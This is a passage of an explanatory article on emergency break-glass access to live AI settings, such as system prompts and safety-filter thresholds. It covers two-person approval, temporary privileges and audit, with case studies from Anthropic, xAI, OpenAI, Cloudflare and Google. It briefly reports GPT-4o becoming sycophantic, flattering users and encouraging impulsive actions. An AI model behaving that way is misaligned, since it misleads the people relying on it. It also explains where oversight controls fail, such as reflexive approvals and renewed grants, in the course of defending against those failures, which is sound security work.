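# Break-glass emergency access to production AI configuration and its after-the-fact audit

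## What break-glass access is and which approval it bypasses

Break-glass access is a prepared way to bypass a system's normal access or approval rules in an emergency, on condition that the system records the act and someone reviews it afterwards. Hospitals use it to let doctors open patient records they are not normally allowed to see. Software companies use it to repair live services when the usual procedure is too slow or has broken down. Companies that run AI services need it too, because a few settings govern how a chatbot or coding assistant behaves, and a bad setting keeps affecting users until someone changes it.

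Break-glass access usually bypasses two-person control, which requires a second authorised person to approve a given change. It often does this by giving one person unilateral access, which they can use without anyone else's approval. The second person then checks the change after it is made instead of before.

### Production AI configuration

Engineers call the systems that real users depend on "production." Production AI configuration means the settings that change how a live AI service behaves without retraining the model. An edit may be just one sentence or one number.

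The system prompt is the instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, telling the model to keep its answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wider testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default setting for reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March to cut waiting times. Users reported that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

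Safety filters have their own settings. Many services run a classifier, a model that scores each message for signs of a forbidden subject. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists classifiers among the safeguards on its released models. The filter threshold is the score at which the service blocks a message. Lowering it blocks more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones. Model routing rules determine which of several models answers a request, for instance by sending a message that trips the filter to an older model.

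A feature flag turns a behaviour on or off, and a monitoring rule determines what the service logs and whom it alerts. The two can be linked unintentionally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers from blocking content and disabled the logging of what they caught. It stayed on for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but staff had to use the raw conversations because the flag had removed the record that a reviewer would normally start from.

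How fast such an edit spreads depends on how the company distributes it. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, has a system that sends a configuration change to 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces two outages to that speed. On 18 November 2025 an automatic update to its bot-detection classifier disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December a change to a security tool cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had long sent new software through a series of gates, but had let configuration skip them. Some AI settings spread more slowly. Anthropic removed the Claude Code line as part of a numbered software release. But a prompt or threshold stored on the company's own servers can take effect for every user as soon as the servers read the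 new value.

### One ordinary change, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to add a sentence to a system prompt, and there is no emergency. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues that draws on practice at Google, describes a sequence of steps for distributing a configuration file to web servers. Most of those steps also apply to a prompt.

The engineer first submits the edit to a version control system, which shows the changes line by line and keeps every earlier version of the file. This catches stray edits elsewhere in the file and lets the engineer restore a known good version. Automated tests come next, and for a prompt these are mostly evaluations, which score the model's answers on fixed sets of tasks and catch drops in quality large enough to measure. After the April episode, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations for every change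 to Claude Code's system prompt.

A second authorised person then reads the change and approves or rejects it. Barrett and colleagues credit this step with preventing mistakes and unintended policy breaches, and with deterring malicious insiders. It also makes an attack harder, since an intruder must either compromise another employee or write a change that a colleague will approve. These benefits depend on the approver being able to refuse. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager standing at their desk, in which case the second approval adds little.

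After approval, automation sends the change to a small group of servers, the "canaries", checks that they are healthy, and gradually widens the group. This staged rollout catches faults that both people missed before many users are affected. Cloudflare releases software to its own employees first and then to growing percentages of customers, and its system can automatically undo a release if it detects an anomaly. Health is harder to check in an AI service because a chatbot that has become slightly worse at its job produces no error message. Soak periods therefore hold a change at one stage for a set time before it goes further. Anthropic now plans them for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

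The last step is a log entry that records who pushed the change, when they pushed it, and a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. An investigator can match the hash to a version in version control. If the live configuration matches no stored version, somebody bypassed the procedure.

The sequence still lets faults through. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but instead cleared it on every later turn. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. The short-answers line had also gone through multiple weeks of internal testing. An emergency edit that skips approval therefore gives up real but incomplete protection, and dropping the approver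 while keeping the canaries gives up much less than dropping both.

### From the fire alarm to the server room

The name comes from the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. According to Firewize's *Manual Call Point ("MCP")*, the device is usually called a "Break Glass Alarm" in Australia, Asia and Europe, and a "pull station" in North America. Anyone can use it without a key or permission, but breaking the glass is conspicuous and leaves evidence, which discourages idle use. Break-glass access in computing likewise has a deliberately weak barrier and leaves a strong record of its use.

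Medicine adopted the idea early because patients can be harmed when clinicians cannot open a record. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper by the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, proposed emergency access to medical devices and information systems when the normal login fails or cannot be completed. Two years later, the term had a different meaning at Hospital S. João in Porto, where more than 500 doctors used a shared electronic record. The login worked there, but access rules kept most doctors from seeing sensitive items such as HIV results. *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes the procedure they designed. The system warns the doctor that she is not authorised and that it will record her next actions. It then waits for her to decline or pick a reason, notifies her superior if she goes ahead, and logs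 every action for later analysis.

Before the software existed, staff at the hospital could already walk into the paper records room and read anything there. The only safeguard was the chance that somebody would see them and grow suspicious. The electronic version added a record of who had looked. Ferreira and colleagues wrote before the tools for managing the notifications were finished, and they already wondered whether managers would receive too many notifications to bother reading them.

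In American health care, the federal health-privacy rule requires a procedure for emergency access, as the University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* notes. The meaning of emergency access still varies. In HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), written for users of a network that shares records among care providers, it means bypassing the patient's consent, and only organisations that routinely handle medical emergencies may do so. Hospitals have also counted how often staff use emergency access, and those counts are useful for comparison later.

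The Porto design drew on computer-security research, including a paper by Povey on "optimistic security", published in 2000, and a 2004 proposal by Rissanen, Firozabadi and Sergot for letting users override access control at their own discretion, so computing did not simply borrow the idea from hospitals. Engineers who run large online services now routinely use the term "break-glass", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Barrett and colleagues use it for a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely, while Cloudflare's break-glass procedures let certain people raise their own privileges to deal with a severe incident.

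### Three obstacles at 3 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chat assistant with a safety filter that scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at 0.8 or above. At 3 a.m. an alert wakes the on-call engineer. Since an update the previous evening, the filter has wrongly given high scores to ordinary medical questions, and the assistant is refusing people who ask about the dose of a common painkiller. The engineer wants to raise the threshold to 0.9 until the morning. Company rules require a second approver, but neither of the two colleagues on the list answers her call.

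Her edit changes one number, and she can reverse it quickly. But it weakens a safeguard for every user, and some of the messages that score between 0.8 and 0.9 may be ones the filter is meant to stop. A company would want a second person to approve a change like this.

The access she needs depends on what is stopping her. Her account may not have permission to edit the filter, since careful companies minimize standing access, the privileges a person holds all the time. In that case she needs temporary extra privilege, which engineers call just-in-time elevation. She requests the permission for a stated reason, and the system removes it when its time runs out. Elevation allows her to make the edit, but it does not in itself remove the need for someone to review it.

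Or she may already have the permission, but the deployment tool won't publish her edit without a second person's approval. Then she needs an emergency override, a flag or command that lets a change go live without the usual review.

The engineer may also be unable to get in at all because the login system or the approval tool has failed too. Engineers call this a lockout. Extra privileges or an override flag won't help if the system that has to grant the privileges or read the flag is down. Cloudflare reports that security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during both of its 2025 outages. Circular dependencies, in which the tool for repairing a system relies on that same system, slowed the work further.

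| Kind of break-glass access | What it bypasses | What normally remains in force |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary extra privilege | The limit on what this person's account may do | Login, a stated reason, automatic expiry and logging; review of the change too, unless the new privilege allows direct edits to the live system |
| Emergency override | Approval by a second person before the change goes live; in some designs also the tests and the staged rollout | Login, the person's ordinary permissions, version history and logging |
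| Access during a lockout | The login or authorisation system itself | A short list of eligible people, physical control of the places from which they can connect, and close monitoring, though the log may record little more than the opening of a session |

All three require after-the-fact review, in which someone examines the access or change to judge whether it was justified and what must be undone or fixed. In practice the rows can overlap, because a single broad emergency account may bypass everything in the middle column at once. Barrett and colleagues warn that such broad access often skips some or all safety checks.

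Break-glass access can still involve a second person. The same chapter recommends second-person approval as an emergency mechanism, in which a colleague authorises the engineer to perform an unusual action directly, without the slower process of version control and code review. This preserves most of the protection when two people are available, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't reach a colleague.

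A real edit shows the difference between break-glass access and a plain breach of the rules. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X, so that it gave a set response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, in which xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had circumvented the existing code review for prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for another unapproved change to the prompt in February.

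Like the hypothetical edit, the May edit reached the public without a second person approving it. xAI did not describe an emergency or a declared bypass procedure with a stated reason, and it did not disclose who made the change or how it got past review. The company promised measures so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". Taken literally, a rule like that would also stop the engineer with the misfiring filter from making an emergency change.

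## When an AI service cannot wait for a second approval

An engineer at an AI company has two main reasons to change a live setting without waiting for a colleague's approval. The service may be down or badly impaired, or somebody may be using it to do harm. In either case, the harm continues until the change goes live, so looking for an approver prolongs it.

### What a minute of waiting costs

The harm from an outage is mostly failed requests. On 10 February, demand for a GPT-5.2 model exceeded the capacity of its assigned servers, and conversations on paid ChatGPT plans failed at elevated rates for about 105 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Users lose time and the company loses revenue and goodwill, but most of the loss stops when the service returns. The harm per minute can also rise as an outage goes on. When ChatGPT logins began failing on 3 February, users' apps kept retrying, and the extra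 traffic overloaded other systems and slowed recovery in one region (OpenAI, 2026).

Active abuse can do harm that cannot be undone. Around the new year of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated over eleven days. From that sample, it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including 23,000 of children. At that rate, waiting ten minutes for an approver would have meant about 1,900 more images. But X restricted the feature only on 14 January, five days after the sample period ended, so nearly all of the harm happened in the days before the company acted.

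Abuse can also cause an outage. On 31 March 2026, customers of GitLab, a software development platform, began getting errors from the Claude models in its AI tools. GitLab's *Elevated count of Claude Opus 4.6 rate limit exceeded errors* (2026) traces the errors to automated trial accounts at a single internet address, which sent over 68% of the requests to one of GitLab's AI services and exhausted a quota that all customers shared. GitLab advised customers to switch temporarily to a different model, which reduced the harm from any further delay while its engineers worked on a block.

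### The trade-off as a formula

Let *c* be the harm per minute while the problem continues, and *t* the number of minutes that approval takes. *H* is the harm that a bad change would do. The chance that the change is bad is *p0* without review and *p1* with it. An engineer who waits accepts a cost of c·t, plus a remaining risk worth p1·H. An engineer who goes ahead alone avoids the delay and accepts a risk worth p0·H. Bypass therefore pays only if

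**c·t > (p0 − p1)·H**

The left side is the cost of the delay, and the right side is the risk added by skipping the review.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the problem costs $5,000 a minute, a bad change would cost $2 million, and review lowers the chance of a bad change by 3 percentage points. Skipping review then adds $60,000 of expected harm (0.03 × $2 million), which equals the cost of a twelve-minute delay. The engineer should therefore wait if the delay would be ten minutes, but go ahead without review if it would be thirty.

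| Approval delay (invented figures) | Cost of waiting at $5,000 a minute | Better choice | Harm per minute above which bypass would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $10,000 | Wait | $30,000 |
| 5 minutes | $25,000 | Wait | $12,000 |
| 10 minutes | $50,000 | Wait | $6,000 |
| 12 minutes | $60,000 | Equal | $5,000 |
| 30 minutes | $150,000 | Bypass | $2,000 |

A fast approver removes most of the reason to bypass approval. If a company keeps a second engineer on call who answers within five minutes, an emergency has to cost more than $12,000 a minute before going ahead alone is worthwhile. Bypass still makes sense in those rare emergencies and on nights when the second engineer doesn't answer.

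The delay *t* is the time a finished change waits for a second approval. It excludes the time spent finding the fault, which the engineer would need anyway. An approver who joins the incident call early can follow the diagnosis and approve the fix almost as soon as it is ready.

AI companies do not publish *p0* or *p1*, and it is easy to overestimate the gap between them. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of testing before it lowered the quality of Claude Code. Where reviewers would have missed the fault anyway, skipping review adds no risk. But people working in a hurry probably make more mistakes, which raises *p0*. During the shortage of 10 February, OpenAI's engineers moved server capacity between service tiers. Some of that capacity had an incompatible configuration and caused a small number of further errors until they removed it.

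*H* depends heavily on how far a bad change spreads before someone stops it. If a staged rollout cut the harm in the invented example to a tenth, or $200,000, skipping the approver would add only $6,000 of risk, and bypass would be worthwhile after little more than a minute's delay. The engineer has to count the rollout time as part of the delay. Even so, skipping the approver is much less risky if the engineer keeps the staged rollout.

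### Cloudflare's two outages

Both of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 began with a change sent through its fast, ungated configuration channel.

The change of 18 November was automatic. Cloudflare's bot-detection classifier relies on a file listing the traits it should examine in each web request. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and the company sent each new version to every machine because attackers change their tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed the file past a built-in limit of 200, and the newer version of the software that handles customers' traffic crashed when it read the file.

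The first customers saw errors at 11:28. Only part of the database had received the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on other firms' servers, coincidentally went down too. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30. Cloudflare later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, although its own timeline shows three hours between the first errors and the main repair.

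Cloudflare sent these files through a permanent channel for urgent changes, so nobody decided to skip a review that morning. The channel carried one file every five minutes, or 288 a day, far too many for a second person to approve. An automatic check on each file, or a release to a few servers first, would have suited the problem better.

The outage of 5 December began when Cloudflare tried to protect its customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. The vulnerability had become public days earlier, and Cloudflare wanted to act before attackers could exploit it. Its firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory for inspection, and engineers began raising that amount from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. According to Cloudflare (2025), this change went out through the gradual deployment system. During the rollout, the engineers noticed that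 an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through the fast channel.

They did it with a killswitch, a command that quickly disables a misbehaving firewall rule. They followed the written procedure, which had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied the killswitch to this type of rule. Doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. At 08:47, sites that accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served began returning errors. Engineers declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts, reversed the change at 09:11, and had service back a minute later.

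Cloudflare used the fast route for housekeeping, turning off a testing tool, even though the urgent change had gone through the slow, guarded one. The tool had no effect on customer traffic and "was not needed at that time", and Cloudflare gives no sign that leaving it on for another hour would have hurt anyone. With *c* close to zero, even a small added risk outweighs the delay.

The outages are strong evidence against skipping a staged rollout but weak evidence about skipping an approver, because Cloudflare does not say whether a second person approved either change. A colleague who read the December change would have seen an ordinary use of a documented command and might well have approved it.

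Two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Cloudflare was apologising for two outages and had reason to sound cautious, but it also had reason to defend its speed because it sells fast protection against attackers. It then rebuilt the channel, and reports that in most cases its configuration changes now spread progressively, with health checks and automatic rollback. A server that cannot read a new bot-detection file now keeps using the old one, which lowers *H* even when a bad file gets through.

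### Emergency edits at AI companies

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the problem was clear by Sunday, and that late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

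The edit was a few sentences long. Willison (2025) published the leaked wording in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee who announced the fix blamed the original prompt. The company later said that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. The edit may still have helped, but the first explanation for it was wrong, which is a common risk of hurried repairs.

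OpenAI does not say who approved the prompt change or whether any review was shortened. There would have been little reason to skip a second approver, because users had already had the faulty model for about two days, and waiting half an hour for approval would have lengthened that by roughly 1%.

The faulty model had passed normal review. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and chose to launch. Review of this kind barely lowers the chance of a bad change in behaviour, so the formula would favour bypassing it for similar changes. Improving the review is a better response, and OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests.

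OpenAI's incident reports from 2026 describe other emergency edits. The login failures of 3 February began at 12:12 p.m. Pacific time with a configuration change that had caused no trouble in staging, a test copy of the live system. Engineers switched off one feature flag, and services started to recover at about 1:01 p.m. One region did not fully recover until 3:05 p.m., because the flood of retries had also slowed the system that distributes configuration. An outage can therefore delay an emergency edit by slowing the system that delivers it.

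Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the safest emergency change because that version has already run in production, but the rollback has to stay in place. OpenAI (2026) reports that a routing change on 25 July broke logins and other functions across ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer service. Engineers undid the change by 2:50 a.m. and tried to block it from being deployed again. A bug made the block ineffective, and an automated deployment reapplied the faulty configuration, causing a second outage from 4:24 to 4:58 a.m. Having a colleague check the block after the rollback does not delay the rollback and might catch a fault like this one.

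Some protections don't need a second person. On 14 July a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to too few servers, and users had trouble loading the site for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) promised previews of a routing change's likely effects, confirmation prompts, and limits on how much traffic an engineer can move at once. A preview takes seconds to read and could lower *p0* considerably, so it is worth using even in an emergency.

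OpenAI does not say in these reports whether a second person approved the repair. The reports are good evidence that AI companies fix live services by editing configuration under time pressure, but they do not describe anyone bypassing approval to do it.

### Tightening and loosening a safeguard

An emergency change can tighten a safeguard, for example by blocking more messages or cutting off an account, or loosen it, for example by raising a filter's threshold or turning a protection off. One appealing rule would let one person tighten a safeguard alone but require two people to loosen it.

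Three reasons support the distinction. People who lose service complain, so a company usually learns of an excessive block quickly and can lift it. A loosened safeguard produces few complaints because the people who benefit from it have no reason to report it. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on its contractors' platforms stayed on for eleven months. Harm from a weakened filter may also be permanent, and a malicious insider would usually have more to gain from loosening a filter than from tightening one.

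Loosening tends to increase *H* in the formula. Suppose a wrongly loosened filter could lead to $50 million of harm, again an invented figure, and the other numbers stay the same. Skipping review would then add $1.5 million of risk, and the engineer should be willing to wait up to five hours.

But tightening can also do serious damage. On 23 July 2026 a maintenance fault at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT and other services. OpenAI (2026) reports that service had begun to recover at 11:16 a.m. when the provider's automated defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, started to drop OpenAI's traffic. This caused a second wave of errors that ended only at about 2:26 p.m., after engineers had worked with the provider to lift those defences from critical systems. No human had approved the tightening, but reversing it took people at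 two companies, which worked somewhat like requiring a second approval.

Smaller cases follow the same pattern. OpenAI traced some complaints about Codex usage limits running out quickly to abuse-prevention systems that had wrongly restricted some accounts. In Cloudflare's November outage, customers on its older software saw no crash, but the bot detector gave all their visitors a score of zero, so sites with rules to block bots would have turned away many real people.

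The breadth of a change therefore matters more than whether it tightens or loosens restrictions. GitLab responded to the abuse of 31 March with a rule blocking one internet address. The rule stopped over 15,000 events without affecting other customers, though some unusual traffic continued from other addresses. In the invented example, if a mistake in such a narrow rule would cost $20,000, skipping review adds $600 of risk, less than eight seconds of delay would cost. A block on every new account could cost as much as wrongly loosening a restriction, so it should require the same approval.

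Companies can often make a block narrower. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a safeguard that diverts some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, when an account appears to pose a cybersecurity risk. OpenAI plans to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, so that a user affected by a false alarm would lose one answer from the stronger model rather than continuing access to it. X's response to the Grok images restricted one function for everyone. DW quotes the company's statement that it had stopped all users, including paying ones, from having the Grok account edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Few legitimate users would miss that function. The standalone Grok app reportedly still allowed such edits, so a quick restriction can also be incomplete.

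If a rule requires less approval for changes that tighten restrictions, someone must decide which changes qualify. Switching off Cloudflare's testing tool looked like neither tightening nor loosening, and it caused an outage. The rule gives little protection if the engineer who wants to skip approval also classifies the change. A safer rule would let an engineer add a block without a second approval only if the tool limits how much traffic the block can affect and removes the block after a few hours.

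An emergency change that loosens a control especially needs an end date, because nobody has an immediate reason to remove a workaround that keeps the service running. During Cloudflare's November outage, some organisations had reason to route their traffic around Cloudflare, which would also bypass its firewall. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for these organisations to answer afterwards, including who approved the emergency routing changes and whether there is a plan to undo them.

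The engineer with the misfiring filter at 3 a.m. wants to loosen a safeguard for every user, which is the kind of change that most needs a second approval. It may be better for her to restore the version of the filter that ran before the previous evening's update, when the trouble began. That would probably stop the false alarms about painkillers and keep the threshold at 0.8.

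## Temporary privileges granted on request

The engineer may need only a single command to restore the earlier version of the filter, but she may first have to use just-in-time elevation to get permission to run it.

### From eligibility to expiry

Long before an emergency, the company makes an engineer eligible for a role, which is a named bundle of permissions such as the right to edit filter settings. Eligibility only lets her ask for the role. Once she activates it, she has the same permissions as a permanent holder, as Microsoft points out in its guide to Privileged Identity Management, its tool for temporary access. Making access temporary therefore doesn't narrow a role that is too broad. If the only role available makes her an owner of the whole system, she can fix the filter, but she can also turn off the logs or give somebody else access.

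An engineer responding to an alert chooses a role and says how long she needs it. If she hasn't found the fault yet, she has good reason to ask for the maximum, so a short default helps. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes the rules of one team at a marketing-software company, partly as a proposal. Access requested through that team's own tool lasts 30 minutes by default, but engineers can ask for up to eight hours.

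She also has to give a reason, but in a free-text field she can write almost nothing. A sample request in the Emarsys instructions, for a test copy of a system, gives only "Testing" as its reason. Barrett and colleagues recommend a structured justification, which is a reference to an incident, bug or customer case that software can look up. The tool can then reject an invented number, or check that a support worker is opening only the records of the customer who asked for help. A genuine incident number still doesn't show that the engineer needs this particular role.

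A colleague then approves or refuses the request. If requests are frequent and nearly all legitimate, approving can become a reflex. Emarsys approvers can approve requests from a link in an email, and the team's tool leaves the approver's reason blank by default. Frequent requests also create pressure for a lighter process. Google Cloud customers can require Google staff to get their approval before accessing customer data. *Introducing audit-only mode for Access Transparency* (Harrison, 2025) announced a less demanding mode and mentioned how often administrators had been reviewing requests under the old one.

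Barrett and colleagues note that someone who approves a single well-defined action knows much more precisely what they are authorising than someone who adds a colleague to a powerful group. They also warn that if everyone uses the same kind of company workstation, an intruder who can take over the requester's machine can probably take over the approver's too. Their remedy is to make the requester also confirm very risky operations on a separate, hardened phone.

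After approval, the system adds the engineer to the role and logs what she does while she holds it. If she changes a threshold to 0.9, a reviewer can see the whole action in one log line. An open-ended server session leaves a long transcript that may be hard to interpret, even if it is complete.

When a grant expires, the system removes the engineer from the role, but she can request another. If she renews a two-hour grant throughout her shift, she effectively has standing access. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* gives a limit of ten open grants per user for the same set of roles, so a user may keep the privilege through another grant when one expires.

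Her changes also remain after her privilege expires. If she raised the threshold to 0.9, it stays at 0.9, and she may need a new request to change it back.

### How much exposure it removes

Suppose 40 engineers have standing access to the filter settings. Over a 30-day month, that adds up to 40 × 30 × 24 = 28,800 privilege-hours, nearly all of them while the engineers are asleep or working on something else. If they instead receive 25 two-hour grants that month, the total falls to 50 privilege-hours, a 576-fold reduction. Someone who broke into a random engineer's account at a random moment would then have about a 0.2% chance of finding the privilege active.

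Long grants and repeated renewals use up much of this gain, as a few other invented patterns show.

| How the 40 engineers get access | Privilege-hours in a 30-day month | Share of the standing total |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 28,800 | 100% |
| Each takes an eight-hour grant on 21 working days | 6,720 | 23% |
| Two on-call engineers renew without a break | 1,440 | 5% |
| 25 grants of 24 hours | 600 | 2% |
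| 25 grants of two hours | 50 | 0.2% |

Shortening the hours a privilege is active does not reduce risk in proportion, because a thief who controls an eligible engineer's account can request a grant himself. If the system approves requests automatically, he may have the privilege within seconds, and the company gains little except a log entry. The Emarsys team accepts this limit for some of its service accounts, the identities that programs use to log in, because automatic elevation would protect them against accidental use but not against an attacker who has the credentials. The approver provides most of the protection against a thief who knows how the system works.

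In the talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) estimate how the risk of an accidental outage grows with the number of people who have access. They assume 14 engineers for each service, enough to keep two on call at all times, and a 0.1% chance that each engineer makes a mistake leading to a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage among *n* engineers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is just under 1.4% for one team of 14 and more than 75% for the 1,400 engineers behind 100 services.

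The 0.1% is an assumption, and the calculation treats each person's mistakes as independent of everyone else's. Temporary access would remove only part of the risk, because engineers make some mistakes while doing work that needs the privilege, often in a hurry. It does help with slips such as typing a command into the wrong window, which Czapiński and Wolafka list among the causes of outages. The command fails if the engineer has no active grant for the system behind that window.

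### Google's access on demand and safe proxies

Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (June 2024) describes combining temporary privilege with two-person control. Engineers are eligible members of a production role, an identity that can run programs and read, write or delete the data it owns. To use the role, an engineer requests a grant of "access on demand", gives a business reason and waits for another authorised person to approve, a step Google calls multi-party authorization. The grant typically lasts less than a day.

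For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency, which rules out routine maintenance and curiosity. However, this condition is only as strong as the rule for declaring an emergency, and Google Cloud does not say whether the engineer requesting access can open the incident herself.

Google applies its strictest settings to what it calls foundational services, such as the systems that manage identities and permissions, where a fault or an intruder could affect every product. Nobody may access these services alone, even in an emergency, except to resolve a lockout. Access is granted so rarely that a security team audits each grant. Other services adopt the controls at different speeds, and Google Cloud acknowledges that some need more time.

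An access-on-demand grant still gives the engineer everything in the role. Google avoids most grants by having engineers work through safe proxies, which run a limited set of commands on their behalf. One example is its Tool Proxy. To stop a job on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's machines, an engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name and address in front. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to the administrators' group. Because stopping a job can cause an outage, the proxy waits for a lead administrator's approval before it runs the command and returns the output. The server refuses direct connections outside break-glass situations, so she can't bypass the proxy.

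Google Cloud's policies let engineers run harmless commands, such as listing how much computing capacity a service is using, without approval, but engineers need a colleague's approval to delete files or shut down a service. A proxy can also slow a change down, for instance by restarting machines gradually, so that a mistake affects fewer of them before someone notices.

A proxy for the misfiring filter might offer commands to show the current threshold, restore the previous version and set a new threshold. The company could let the on-call engineer view and restore settings without approval but require approval for a new threshold. An attacker who took over her account could then do little without approval beyond restoring an older filter.

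Proxies have drawbacks too. They take work to maintain, an error in their rules can block authorized users or admit unauthorized ones, and engineers may resent losing direct access. They are also a tempting target for intruders, although Google limits the damage by running each request under the caller's identity, so the proxy has no high privileges. If a proxy or something it depends on fails, engineers lose their normal way in, so Google runs several copies and keeps a break-glass route for emergencies.

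*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes how the speakers' privacy and security team at Google changes production systems. The team prefers full automation, then a guided tool, then a single command that a colleague has approved for one use. Direct emergency access is the last resort. The team began enforcing this order as policy at the start of 2022, and its use of approved manual commands fell to half the previous year's level. This shows that such a reduction is possible, but its size elsewhere is unknown because the speakers give no absolute numbers and describe only their own team.

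The same team also uses approved commands for some routine work. It rotates a few unusual credentials by hand because automating the job would save only a couple of hours a year. That seems sensible, but it means that a count of approved manual commands includes routine work as well as emergencies.

A newer Google Cloud document, from February 2025, describes similar rules for staff access to customers' data. Access is denied by default and temporary when granted, and tools evaluate the reason an engineer gives. Customers can sometimes demand a veto over such access, but during an outage engineers may proceed without the customer's approval, and the tools log what they do. This exception does not mean that a Google engineer may act alone, because approval by a colleague is a separate safeguard.

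Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, propose a finer-grained model in which software checks each action as it happens, then allows it, refuses it or issues a challenge, such as a request for a reason, a touch of a security key, a selfie or a manager's approval. In one of their examples, an administrator who has been looking up answers to basic questions about a system suddenly attempts a rapid series of risky operations, and the software stops him until he touches his key. They argue that companies need decisions at this speed partly because AI agents may inherit all of their users' permissions.

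The proposal addresses two of the failures in ordinary just-in-time elevation. Software could check a stated reason against the contents of a document while the person waits, and it could skip challenges in low-risk cases so that people take the remaining ones more seriously. But the software could also misjudge requests during an incident, when engineers often behave unusually for good reasons. The paper describes a vision for access to company resources in general and does not revise the 2024 scheme for production services.

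### The estimate that 13% of outages were preventable

Under Google's Zero Touch Prod programme, every change to a live system must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through an audited break-glass mechanism. Safe proxies are one of the programme's tools. Google estimates that the programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of Google's outages.

The estimate comes from a talk that Czapiński and Wolafka gave in October 2019. Google set criteria for which outages to count, applied them to what the slides call a "statistically relevant" set of post-mortems (engineers' written accounts of what went wrong), and extrapolated the result to all its post-mortems. The slides also state that the savings significantly exceeded the cost of adopting the programme, but they give no amounts.

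They don't give the number of post-mortems or the criteria either, so nobody outside Google can calculate a margin of error. The denominator is also unclear. The slides refer to 13% of outages "in scope", while Google's chapter on safe proxies refers to all "Google-evaluated" outages. If Google left out failures that such tools could not affect, the share of all its outages was lower than 13%. The claim that a tool would have prevented past outages is also hypothetical, and it came from people recommending the tool.

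Even if accurate, the 13% figure reflects all of Zero Touch Prod, which combines temporary privileges with automation, safety checks and limits on how fast changes spread. Any of these other measures may account for most of it. The estimate is also seven years old and comes from a company with an unusually large number of machines and engineers. It is reasonable evidence that the tools together would have helped with a noticeable minority of Google's outages. The share could be quite different for AI configuration, since tighter access does not stop a faulty change that passes normal review.

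### Microsoft's and Amazon's tools

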